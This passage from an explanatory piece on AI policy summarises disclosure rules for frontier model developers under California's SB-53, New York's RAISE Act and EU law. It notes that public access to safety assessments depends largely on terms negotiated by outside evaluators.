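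Existing laws require more disclosure than auditing. California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and why as far as they safely can. The law does not require an outside audit, and developers' summaries of risks from internal use go to the state confidentially. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties to publish safety policies and report incidents from January 2027. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary EU code adds outside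 evaluations, with exceptions, but the full reports go to regulators and the public gets at most a summary. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which is also voluntary. For now, what the public can see of such assessments therefore depends largely on the terms that evaluators can negotiate.
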